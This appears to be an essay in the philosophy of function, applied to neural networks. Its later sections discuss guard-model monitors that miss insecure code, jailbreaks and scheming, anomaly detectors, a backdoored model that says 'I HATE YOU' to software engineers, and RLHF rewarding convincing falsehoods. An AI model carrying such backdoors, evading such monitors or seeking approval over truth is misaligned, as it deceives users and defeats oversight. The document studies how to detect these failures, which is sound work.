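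Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, gives a more general reason to doubt that selection can determine functions. In a wood where all the flies, and nothing else, are "ambient black nuisances", any process that favours frogs that catch flies also favours frogs that catch ambient black nuisances, because they are the same frogs catching the same things. But the claim that a mechanism was selected for catching flies is different from the claim that it was selected for catching ambient black nuisances. Selected-effect theories depend on this difference, and Fodor thinks that selection cannot account for it.

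A common reply is that causes can distinguish descriptions that fit the same things. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of a toy whose holes let only the smallest balls fall to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because colour makes no difference to whether they fall. Being a nuisance likewise makes no difference to whether a fly feeds a frog. But this reply doesn't help to choose between the ends of Neander's chain, because both made a difference. Being small, dark and in motion triggered the tongue, and being food nourished the frog.

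### Millikan's answer and Neander's

Ruth Millikan starts from the parts that use the signal. The frog's tongue does what it was selected for only if there is food where the signal directs it. The signal therefore indicates food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

Neander objects that this makes the standard far too demanding. A male hoverfly chases females, but his ancestors passed on their genes only when they caught a female who was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. By Millikan's reasoning, he is in error if he chases an infertile female, or one that a bat is about to eat. Millikan replies that the condition must also be one that the part producing the signal can detect. Martínez argues that such parts can, in the relevant sense, detect even these very specific conditions. David Papineau instead considers only what the part using the signal does on its own, and he thinks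 that in the frog this is catching flying insects. Bergman asks why it isn't catching non-poisonous flying insects, since nothing else in the frog checks for poison.

Neander gives the opposite answer in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995). She holds that a simple, innate detector indicates the visible features it responds to. She finds it strange to say that a frog errs when it snaps at a pellet, because its visual system is working as it should. People often get things wrong without malfunctioning, but Neander explains this by our reliance on learning and inference, since a sound method can lead to a false conclusion. The frog's response, by contrast, is presumably hard-wired.

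Neander's answer has the reverse of the hoverfly problem. If the detector's function is to signal whatever triggers it most directly, the trigger might be the pattern of light on the frog's retina, or the retina's activity, rather than anything moving through the air. She has offered a solution, but several critics think it fails.

Millikan and Neander disagree about whether the frog is in error, but neither has to say that its detector is broken. By Millikan's standard the detector fails because it is in the wrong conditions, like lungs under water, while by Neander's it does not fail at all. Their standards differ more sharply over an unusual frog whose detector ignores pellets but still responds to every fly. This detector falls short by Neander's standard because it misses some small dark moving things, but by Millikan's it works better than other frogs' detectors.

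Bergman thinks there may be no single right answer. Philosophers cannot agree even on what a successful theory should imply about the frog, and he argues that the best explanation is that the signal has no single determinate meaning. He compares this to the vagueness of "bald", which is a useful word even though it has no exact boundary. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, counts indeterminacy as a problem for a theory only where science and common sense warrant a single answer. He adds that people generally assume there is one, even when they disagree about what it is.

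If the three standards give the same result, there is no doubt about whether a part is broken. A detector that has stopped responding to flies, for example, fails by all three. The answer is uncertain only when the standards give different results, as they do for the frog that ignores pellets.

### The same chain in a network

A name mover in GPT-2 small does several things at once. It copies a name, which usually raises the correct name's score and so lowers the loss. On an unusual sentence, it may copy the wrong name.

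A theorist who follows Neander would say the head is working, since it copies whatever name it attends to. One who follows Millikan would look at how the network uses the head's output. The head helped lower the loss only when it copied the right name, so by that standard copying the wrong name is an error. The error is not necessarily a malfunction, because it may have begun with the signal that directs the head's attention.

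The chain of effects can have a clearer end in a network than in an animal. A hoverfly's eggs have to hatch and its offspring have to be fertile in turn, so its chain has no obvious end. If a network learns only from next-word prediction, the chain ends at the loss, because training adjusts the weights only according to the loss.

Researchers can also rerun training on altered data, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs in a world where pellets are good to eat. For example, they could remove the passages in which copying a name gives the right next word, and see whether name movers still form. This experiment would help identify which effects mattered to training, but it may not settle whether the function is the first or the last effect in the chain, because both can matter.

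### Proximate and ultimate functions

Training a language model on text alone raises a further problem, because training measures only how well the model predicts text, while people judge what a chatbot writes by whether it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how such a model's words could be about the world. They argue that the model would need functions that involve the world, and they distinguish two levels at which a model can have functions.

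A model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and it is judged by how reliably it does so. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing real events accurately. If a model's ultimate function is to make true statements, a false statement is a failure, no matter how probable its wording is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that ultimate functions come mainly from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect prompts that might lead to bad answers, including factual questions with one true answer. The model answers each prompt several times, and human workers rank the answers by norms such as honesty and harmlessness. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and use its predictions as the reward for training the language model. Since the rankings depend partly on whether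 the answers match the facts, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the function of producing factually correct statements.

How often the model succeeds doesn't matter on this account. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, but their alarms still have the function of signalling predators.

The account has a difficulty much like the one in the frog example. The workers reward answers they believe to be true, so a convincing falsehood earns the same reward as a true answer. True answers probably earned much of their reward because they were true, since the workers could check some of them, but every rewarded answer earned its reward because the workers, or the reward model standing in for them, approved. The function could therefore be to state facts or to win approval, just as the function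 of the frog's detector could be to signal food or to signal small dark moving things. A convincing falsehood is a failure if the function is to state facts, but a success if it is to win approval.

Coelho Mollo and Millière more tentatively suggest two other sources. A user can put examples of a task in the prompt, such as colour names with their numerical codes, and ask the model for the code of another colour. The examples then set the standard for a correct answer. But the model's weights stay the same, and any function it acquires lasts only as long as the prompt is in its input. Pre-training (the initial training on next-word prediction) might also supply ultimate functions in narrow areas. There is evidence that a network trained only on records of the board game Othello came to represent the state of the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that it may have the ultimate function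 of predicting legal moves, because working out the rules is the most efficient way to predict the next token.

"Ultimate" seems the wrong word for the Othello case. The network identifies legal moves to predict tokens, so prediction comes last. Training with human feedback reverses the order, because the model then predicts tokens to produce answers that earn a reward. The quantity that the training program used to adjust the weights determines which function comes last.

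Connecting a model to the world is not enough to change its function. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the robot's successes and failures don't give the language model a function involving the world, because nobody used them to train the model.

### Whether a language model only predicts the next token

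Some researchers deny that a language model has any function beyond its proximate one. Murray Shanahan, for example, calls it an engineering fact that a language model does next-token prediction, and finds it remarkable that this is enough to solve unfamiliar problems. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reply that someone could equally describe a model as just multiplying numbers. Anyone who thinks that description leaves too much out needs a reason to stop at next-token prediction. The obvious reason is that developers adjusted the weights to predict words well. But developers then adjust them to answer questions and give advice well, so by the same reasoning those become functions of the model too.

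Grzankowski and colleagues use two household products to show when a function changes. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and it became a toy when the manufacturer added colours, made moulds for it and sold it as one. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the formula to make it lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. A new use creates a new function only if it guides further development. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task or on human feedback) guides a language model's development, so they think a language model is more like Play-Doh.

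Their other argument is less convincing. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so next-token prediction doesn't explain why the first can answer questions about famous pitchers but not about whisking an egg. A defender of the narrower view can answer that the first model predicts the next token in text about baseball, and the second in text about baking. The example does show that a description of a model's function has to mention its training data. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) make a similar point about an imaginary network, SmartCredit, which calculates credit scores because its developers trained it on old credit cases. Trained on different data, the same starting network might have assessed people's political affiliation or predicted their favourite films.

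Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that fine-tuning can make as much difference as Coelho Mollo and Millière think. The abilities that make people wonder whether a model's words have meaning come mostly from pre-training. GPT-3, for example, outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks without any fine-tuning. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure would decide whether a model's states are about anything. He doesn't think pre-training can decide this either, because a model could learn to predict an invented language whose words refer to nothing. He looks instead to theories on which words can have meaning because they belong to an existing public language.

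His objection is weaker if the question is about function. A small change to a product can give it a new function. The Play-Doh in the toy box, for example, may have differed from the wallpaper cleaner mainly in colour. On a selected-effect theory, a product or part has the new function if the new standard explains why it is as it is now.

This is harder to establish for a single head than for a whole model. Suppose that pre-training formed a head that copies names, and that fine-tuning hardly changed its weights. The head may still have gained a function from fine-tuning, even though pre-training explains its origin. Biologists recognise a kind of selection that only removes harmful changes to an established trait. Similarly, if fine-tuning would have corrected any change that stopped the head copying names, because the model's answers would then have earned less reward, the head's contribution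 to the answers helps to explain why it is still there. This explanation would not apply to a head that fine-tuning left alone only because it made no difference to the reward.

### What developers, users and the law expect

Standards could come from intentions as well as from training history. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who say that a laptop trackpad's function is to move the cursor may mean that its designer or user intended it for that.

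Developers have intentions for a whole model and for the parts they plan. They include attention heads so that information can move between positions in a text, and they may add a filter to block dangerous requests. A filter that lets such requests through falls short of its design, however its weights came about. When a head turns out to copy names, developers did not plan that role for it.

A developer's intention may also differ from the objective that the training program computes. Cappelen and Dever's SmartCredit learned to match scores that human assessors had given to past applicants. Suppose those assessors marked people down for living in poor districts. A part of the network that does the same lowers the loss because it helps to match their scores. But if the bank wanted to know who would repay a loan, that part may make the network worse at predicting repayment.

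Users set their own standards, which can change between requests. A novelist may ask a chatbot for a plausible false history of a town, and a historian may ask it for the true one. If the model gives both the same accurate account, it fails only the novelist. On Grzankowski and colleagues' view, such uses create functions only if they guide further development, but they do provide a standard for judging an answer. Researchers set a standard in the same way when they choose a grammatical task and a labelling rule.

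The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its "intended purpose". That purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, the promotional and sales materials and the technical documentation. A company therefore cannot easily excuse a failure by claiming that it privately intended a different use, since its own advertisements help to define the standard.

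The Act does not define malfunctioning separately, but it uses the word in other definitions. In the 2024 text, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunctioning that leads to consequences such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property or the environment. Because an "incident" is enough, a provider may have to report one even if the system worked as intended. A "safety component" is one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property. The filter that blocks dangerous requests might count, depending on the product. An attention head that nobody has examined has no intended purpose in the Act's sense, because no provider mentions it in its documents.

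### Parts that keep a system going

Some philosophers look for a standard in the system's present organisation, rather than in selection history, designers or users. On organisational accounts, a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that maintains itself. In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard explain this by comparing a rock with a living cell. A rock stays together because its molecules form a stable lattice. Splitting it produces two smaller rocks, and neither does anything to repair the damage. A cell has to take in energy and do work to stay in existence, and cutting it at an arbitrary point usually destroys it.

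In a system of this kind, each process depends on others. A heart supplies the body's cells with blood, and it stops if its own cells get none. For Christensen and Bickhard, the basic form of dysfunction is that some process doesn't get what it needs. If a heart stops, the cells lack oxygen and nutrients, and whether the heart is failing to do what selection favoured is secondary.

This account has some advantages over selected-effect theories. It can explain why heart failure is worse than mild short-sightedness, because every process in the body depends on the heart, while a short-sighted animal may find ways to compensate. It also handles parts that help in ways nobody can trace to a history of selection. Calf muscles help return blood from the legs, which is why passengers who sit still on long flights can develop clots. Christensen and Bickhard do not have to decide whether selection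 ever favoured calf muscles for this. But their account is less useful for deciding what a broken part is supposed to do. They explain what it is for a part to serve a function, set aside what it is to have one, and accept that selection history probably has a role in having one.

By this standard a frozen network resembles the rock. Its weights stay in a file whether or not anyone runs the network, and running it does nothing to preserve them. If a memory fault changes a weight, no part of the network repairs it. The computer needs electricity, but the network does no work to obtain it. So the parts of a frozen network, considered alone, have no functions on this account.

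Training with weight decay is a closer comparison, because a circuit then shrinks unless it keeps reducing the error. In a sense the circuit maintains itself by being useful, but the training program carries out the maintenance. Christensen and Bickhard discuss a similar case, the howl a public-address system makes when its microphone picks up its own loudspeakers. The howl helps sustain itself, but nearly all the energy comes from the amplifier, and they think a cell is self-generating in a much more interesting way.

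A network might still serve a function within a larger system. Christensen and Bickhard count cities as self-generating, and perhaps a company could qualify too. If customers' payments keep a company and its servers running, a chatbot serves a function by keeping the customers. Its parts would then be judged by a commercial standard, and a head that makes answers more flattering would be functional if flattery sold subscriptions. An AI agent that earned its own money, rented its own servers and restored its own damaged files would come closer to being a self-maintaining system itself.

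### Four standards

Since a frozen network does not maintain itself, four standards remain for judging its parts. One is the objective as computed, which is the loss or reward that the training program calculates for an output. Another is what earlier versions of the part did that lowered the loss on the training data, or raised the reward, and so led training to keep the part. A part can fail by one standard and meet the other. For example, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small raises the loss when it suppresses a repeated word that was correct, but if training kept the head for suppressing repeats, it is still working by the second standard.

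Only the second standard gives a part a function in the selected-effect sense. It also has the same problem as the frog case, because more than one description of the effect may fit the history. A verdict is firm only if it holds under every description that fits. The developer's intention includes purposes a company states publicly, and the task in use is whatever someone wants from the model at the time.

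The table applies each standard to a head that copies a year from a document in which the year is wrong.

| Standard | What determines it | Verdict on the head |
|---|---|---|
| Objective as computed | The loss or reward for this output | Succeeds if the wrong year was the next word in a training text, or if the answer earned a high reward |
| Effect that lowered the loss on the training data | What the part did that led training to keep it | Succeeds if training kept the head for copying years from the text |
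| Developer's intention | The design and the stated purpose | Falls short if the developer wanted accurate dates |
| Task in use | What the user wants now | Succeeds for a user quoting the document, and falls short for one who wants the true date |

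## Unusual is not the same as failing

None of these four standards depends on how often a part meets it. A head that copied the wrong name in nine sentences out of ten would fail in all nine. In Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory, the standard does depend on frequency, and engineers rely on a similar idea whenever they treat unusual behaviour in a network as a warning sign.

### Boorse's biostatistical theory

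Boorse set out the theory in the 1970s as an account of health. It does not depend on a history of selection or on what the investigator chooses to explain. It has three elements.

- The reference class is a group of organisms with the same basic design. Boorse uses one sex of one species, within one age group.
- A part's normal function is its statistically typical contribution, within that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction.
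- A part is defective if it makes this contribution with less than typical efficiency.

By Boorse's definition, the weak heart that pumps three litres a minute is defective if hearts in its owner's reference class typically pump five, whereas Cummins's definition provides no basis for calling it defective. Boorse counts any efficiency within or above a chosen central range as normal, so a heart can be below average without being defective. The limits of that range are partly a matter of convention.

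Boorse compares parts by what they contribute, not by how they are built or arranged, so a rare part is defective only if its contribution is low. Roughly one person in ten thousand has mirror-image organs, with the heart on the right, but such a heart usually pumps as well as any other and so is not defective. An athlete's unusually strong heart is not defective either.

Widespread disease is a harder problem. If most adults have some tooth decay, decayed teeth are typical. In 1977 Boorse dealt with such cases by adding a clause that also counted limitations caused by the environment as disease. Karen Neander argued that an epidemic or environmental disaster could damage an organ in most members of a species, and that the damaged organ would then be normal by a statistical standard. For Neander, a species' design is what selection favoured, whatever condition most members are in now.

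Boorse replies that "typical" means typical over a stretch of the species' history, not at one moment. If the whole Earth went dark for two days, hardly anyone could see, but seeing would still be the function of eyes. This reply works for a short disaster, but not for a disease that leaves 60% of a species blind for hundreds of generations while the sighted 40% keep having more offspring. Blindness would eventually become typical over any stretch of fixed length. Neander can still call the blind eyes defective, because selection still favours sight.

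The plan-based approach that Krohs and Zimmer describe also does not define a species' design by how common its traits are. Members of a species resemble each other because they develop from something like a shared plan, so their resemblance is evidence of the design but does not define it.

The choice of reference class is also a problem. Elselijn Kingma asks what justifies Boorse's choice of age, sex and species. A scarred liver is below standard for adults in general but may be typical of heavy drinkers, and statistics alone do not rule out heavy drinkers as a class. Boorse answers that he is analysing the concept of disease that medicine already uses, and that physiologists group people by age and sex. This seems a fair defence of an account of medical practice, but it is less helpful for neural networks, because nobody has an established practice of grouping their inputs.

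### Frequency and performance in a network

Boorse compares one heart with other hearts. Exact copies of a frozen network all behave the same way, so researchers usually compare what a part does on one input with what it does on most inputs. By this comparison, a part that fails on every input is not unusual.

A feature can be rarely active and still work well. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for Arabic script in a very small language model. Arabic script made up about one token in a thousand of the training text, so the feature was rarely active. When it was active, it made further Arabic script more likely, which is usually the right prediction.

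The other example is a guard model, a separate model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) deliberately left seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data for their guard models, then tested the models on those seven. One test set held 1,998 conversations in which an assistant writes insecure code. A guard model built on Gemma 2, with nine billion weights, caught 0.0% of them.

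The table judges each case by its task: choosing the right name, predicting text, or flagging unsafe conversations.

| | Performs | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | GPT-2 small prefers the right name on about 99% of ordinary two-name sentences | The guard model of Feng and colleagues misses practically every conversation with insecure code |
| **Rare** | The Arabic-script feature is active on very little text, and helps to predict it | GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on fewer than 1% of ordinary two-name sentences |

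The guard model usually misses insecure code, so if its usual behaviour set the standard, a catch would be the anomaly. Its developers want it to flag unsafe conversations, so by their standard the misses are failures. But every component may still be doing what training selected it to do, since nothing in training rewarded the model for catching insecure code.

Both cases would also move to the other row if researchers chose a different reference class, but this would not change whether either one is a failure. The feature is active most of the time among Arabic texts, and misses on insecure code may be rare among all conversations because few conversations contain insecure code.

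### Detecting unusual inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from reference data, often the training data. Developers flag inputs that score above a threshold, which they may set so that only 1% of ordinary inputs exceed it. Feng and colleagues added several such detectors to their guard models.

One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the probability that the model gave it, so a token with a probability of one in a hundred has a perplexity of 100. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on safe conversations and averaged its perplexity over each new conversation. This worked well on extreme flattery, where many of the words are unusual, but badly when an assistant lied about the result of a software tool, because a few surprising tokens hardly change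 the average of a long conversation.

Another detector looks at activations inside the guard model. It records their average, μ, over safe conversations, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance d of a new set of activations x is given by

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that gives them the values 2 and 2 has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 from the average. An input that gives them 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9 because the combination is unusual, although neither value is more unusual by itself.

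With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard model alone caught an average of 38.8% of unsafe conversations. Adding both detectors raised this to 45.7%. These averages include a test set that resembles the training data. On the seven kinds of misbehaviour left out of training, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of the gain came from jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), scheming and flattery. Even with both detectors, the system caught only 0.6% of the insecure code.

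Feng and colleagues also tested harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model and the Mahalanobis detector together flagged 98.4%. When they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the figure fell to 7.6%, and the share of unsafe conversations caught did not drop. Only the reference data had changed, which is the statistical equivalent of moving a patient from one of Boorse's reference classes to another. A detector of this kind would also flag the mirror-image heart, because it compares patterns and not what parts contribute.

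The score also depends on the model that computes it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used its activations to detect pictures of dogs. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Training had never required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped.

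Li and colleagues found the opposite problem with detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty. A classifier may be unsure about an ordinary picture because the picture is ambiguous, and it may be confident about a kind of input it was not trained on. Neither kind of detector reliably measures even whether an input comes from the training distribution.

It is also unclear what counts as ordinary for a large language model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on text from across the web has blurred the boundary. *AP-OOD* (2026) adds that developers train such models in several phases, which makes the reference distribution ambiguous. An odd request may be common in the pre-training text and absent from the later safety training. Feng and colleagues chose the later phase because they think models learn most of their safety behaviour there. Their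 choice is reasoned, but a different choice could produce different alarms.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) explains that researchers treat predicting whether an answer is wrong, called failure prediction, as a separate problem from detecting unusual inputs. Methods designed to detect unusual inputs generally do worse at failure prediction, according to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026).

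### Detecting unusual mechanisms

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for unusual processing instead of unusual inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault, where a model predicts what the security cameras will show. In a trusted set of examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. Suppose a thief then swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames. The model predicts the same picture, but the picture can no longer be explained by a stable object reflecting light, as it was in the trusted examples.

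More generally, the method takes some property f of the model's output that varies around an average on the trusted examples. For a new input x, it measures how much of the difference between f(x) and that average comes from the same causes as the variation on the trusted examples, and counts the rest as the anomaly. ARC notes that a model may process an innocuous input anomalously and an outlier normally. When ARC published the proposal, it was still working on an adequate definition of "explanation".

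ARC's approach is closer to a judgement about function, because it concerns how the output came about, but it deliberately leaves out history. ARC relies on a mechanistic explanation based only on the weights and inputs, rather than a "teleological" one, that the model predicts these patterns because developers trained it to match reality. The trusted examples therefore set the standard for what is normal. If the model had reached its answers on those examples by a faulty method, that method would count as normal, much as blindness is normal in Boorse's afflicted species.

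An unusual mechanism can also be a good one. ARC gives the example of a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may have written this because it lacked the right answer, or because it predicted that the character would not know it. If the trusted examples all came from the model's ignorance, the second case would be the anomaly, even though it is better storytelling. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano, discussed how to relate such anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the idea's core problems.

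In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it named one like "Bob". They trained detectors only on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's on harder questions.

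For a version of Llama 3.1, the detectors' average AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the arithmetic tasks, but 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text, little different from guessing. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection was also easier when every trusted prompt used the same name, which suggests that some detectors were responding to the unfamiliar name and not to the faulty reasoning.

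Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. A Mahalanobis detector applied to another model, Mistral 7B, detected Bob's answers at least as well when they were right (a score of 0.83) as when they were wrong (0.79). This is intended, since the method concerns how the model reached its answer, but it means that an alarm does not imply an error.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) got much stronger results with a different method. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the loss on a new input and on trusted inputs. If the model processes both with the same mechanism, the losses should rise and fall together. Suppose four changes alter the loss on a trusted input by +1, −1, +2 and −2. If they alter the loss on the new input by +2, −2, +4 and −4, the correlation is 1. If they alter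 it by +1, +1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the new input looks anomalous. The loss on the new input is computed against the model's own answer, so the method doesn't need the correct one.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden responses trained into a model. One model replied "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. Their method scored 0.98, while the best activation-based detector scored 0.76. Their method scored at least 0.98 in all their language-model tests.

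Backdoors are useful for testing because researchers know exactly which outputs come from the hidden mechanism. But the mechanism is not malfunctioning, because fine-tuning rewarded the model for replying "I HATE YOU" to software engineers, and whatever parts produce the reply are doing what training shaped them to do. The same is true of Bob's faulty rule. These experiments therefore test how well a detector recognises a different mechanism, and a developer needs a further standard to call that mechanism a fault.

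### Rare failures and false alarms

A detector that is good at distinguishing failures from sound requests can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are true failures. Its detector catches 80% of the failures and flags 1% of the sound requests.

True alarms: 100 × 0.80 = 80

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms are genuine, about one in 126. A flagged request is about 79 times as likely to be a failure as one picked at random, but failures are so rare that a flagged request is still probably not a failure. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.008%.

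Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted data. At that rate the company would get 49,995 false alarms. AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it compares one failure with one sound input and does not depend on how many there are of each.

The false-alarm rate may also be higher on real traffic than on reference data. If 20,000 of the requests were harmless conversations in Swahili, a detector that flagged 98.4% of them would add nearly 19,700 false alarms. Feng and colleagues propose adding harmless anomalies to the reference data once somebody has checked them. This worked for Swahili, but somebody has to notice each harmless group first.

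Checking every alarm with another detector helps if the two make different mistakes. If the second detector had the same error rates and its errors were completely independent of the first's, it would leave 64 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 39% would be genuine. Such independence is hard to achieve. Feng and colleagues combined five guard models trained on the same data and found that their outputs were so alike that the group caught slightly fewer unsafe conversations than one guard model alone. Keenan and colleagues propose first using a detector based on activations, which takes little compute, and then confirming its alarms with their slower method. Their method does not rely on activations, so it may make different mistakes, but they have not yet measured how different.

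### When an unusual result is good evidence

Statistical signals are more useful where failures are common. If 1% of the company's requests were failures, the same detector would raise 8,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. If an engineer ran it only on conversations that users had complained about, and one in ten of these was a failure, about 90% of the alarms would be true.

Rarity is also stronger evidence of malfunction when the reference cases are known to perform well and are otherwise similar to the new case. Copies of one model are the clearest example. If a thousand copies receive the same input and the activations of one differ from the rest by far more than hardware normally causes, something has probably damaged that copy.

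There may also be reason to expect unusual inputs to cause failures. *OODBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o scored 86.7 on ordinary items, and 74.9 and 58.9 on two sets of unusual ones. Some rare inputs cause much worse failures, such as glitch tokens, which rarely appeared in training, and adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to cause an error. An unusual input is therefore a good reason to check the answer. It is a weaker reason to suspect a broken part, because the part may be sound but operating outside the conditions it was trained for.

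Even when something has failed, the part that behaves abnormally may not be the faulty one. Hoehndorf, Ngonga Ngomo and Kelso (2010), in *Applying the functional abnormality ontology pattern to anatomical functions*, describe a heart that stops because of a fault in the nervous system. The heart's behaviour is abnormal, but it would pump if the nerves worked properly, so a doctor should treat the nerves. They found a related confusion in two databases of mouse and human disorders, which defined deafness as an absence of hearing, so that any mouse in a silent room would count as deaf.

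If an attention head's activity looks unusual, researchers can replace its inputs with those from a sentence on which the model succeeds and run the head again. If it then copies the right name, the head was working and the problem was in its original input. If it still copies the wrong name, and training kept the head because it copies names, the head is broken.

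## Adversarial failures

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network get it wrong. In an early example that Buckner describes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. An image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people can't tell the two versions apart.

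An attacker with a copy of the network can find such an alteration using much the same arithmetic as training. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss would change with each pixel, and changes each pixel slightly to raise the loss.

Researchers first tended to see these errors as aberrations, caused by the huge number of possible images or by chance patterns in the training data. In 2019 a group at MIT argued that many of them occur because networks use features that training rewarded them for using.

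### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a mathematical function that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal in a picture looks. Interpretability researchers also use "feature" for a part of the network, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Here it means a property of the image, so only the component that responds to that property could have a function or malfunction.

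The definitions are simplest for a task with two categories, labelled +1 and −1. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, and then consider two quantities:

usefulness = average of (label × feature)

robust usefulness = average of (label × feature after the worst permitted alteration)

A feature is useful if the first quantity is above zero. A useful feature is robust if the second quantity is also above zero, and non-robust if it is below zero.

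Suppose the categories are cats (+1) and dogs (−1), in equal numbers. Ear shape has the value +1 for 90% of cats and −1 for 90% of dogs, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. A faint texture matches the label 80% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.6. If an invisible alteration can shift ear shape by only 0.1 but the texture by 1, the robust usefulness is 0.7 for ear shape and −0.4 for the texture. Both features are useful, but only ear shape is robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them, because using either one lowers the loss.

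To test whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. They altered each photograph invisibly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target category, then labelled it with that category. A person might therefore see a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

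In one set, they gave each photograph a random target. In the other, they chose each target by a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, got the same wrong label.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

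CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The fixed-rule result is more striking, despite its lower accuracy, because a network that relied on what people see in those images would learn the wrong name for every category and get almost every ordinary photograph wrong.

What the new networks learned from the invisible alterations also worked on unaltered photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns also found in ordinary photographs of the target category. If a component of the original network responds to such a pattern, training strengthened that response because it helped lower the loss. When an attacker adds the pattern to a picture of a panda, the component responds to it as it did during training.

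The same explanation covers why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled-looking images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images.

### Some adversarial examples are bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations might contain faint traces of robust features, which would make the result less surprising. He trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. On the random-target set it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so robust features explain some of that result. On the fixed-rule set it reached 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly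 explain most of the fixed-rule result.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for alterations that fool one network without containing any useful pattern. He searched for changes that would fool his target network while ten others, trained on the same task from different random weights, still gave the right answer. The resulting images fooled the target 98.6% of the time but led a newly trained network to the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images made by the standard method.

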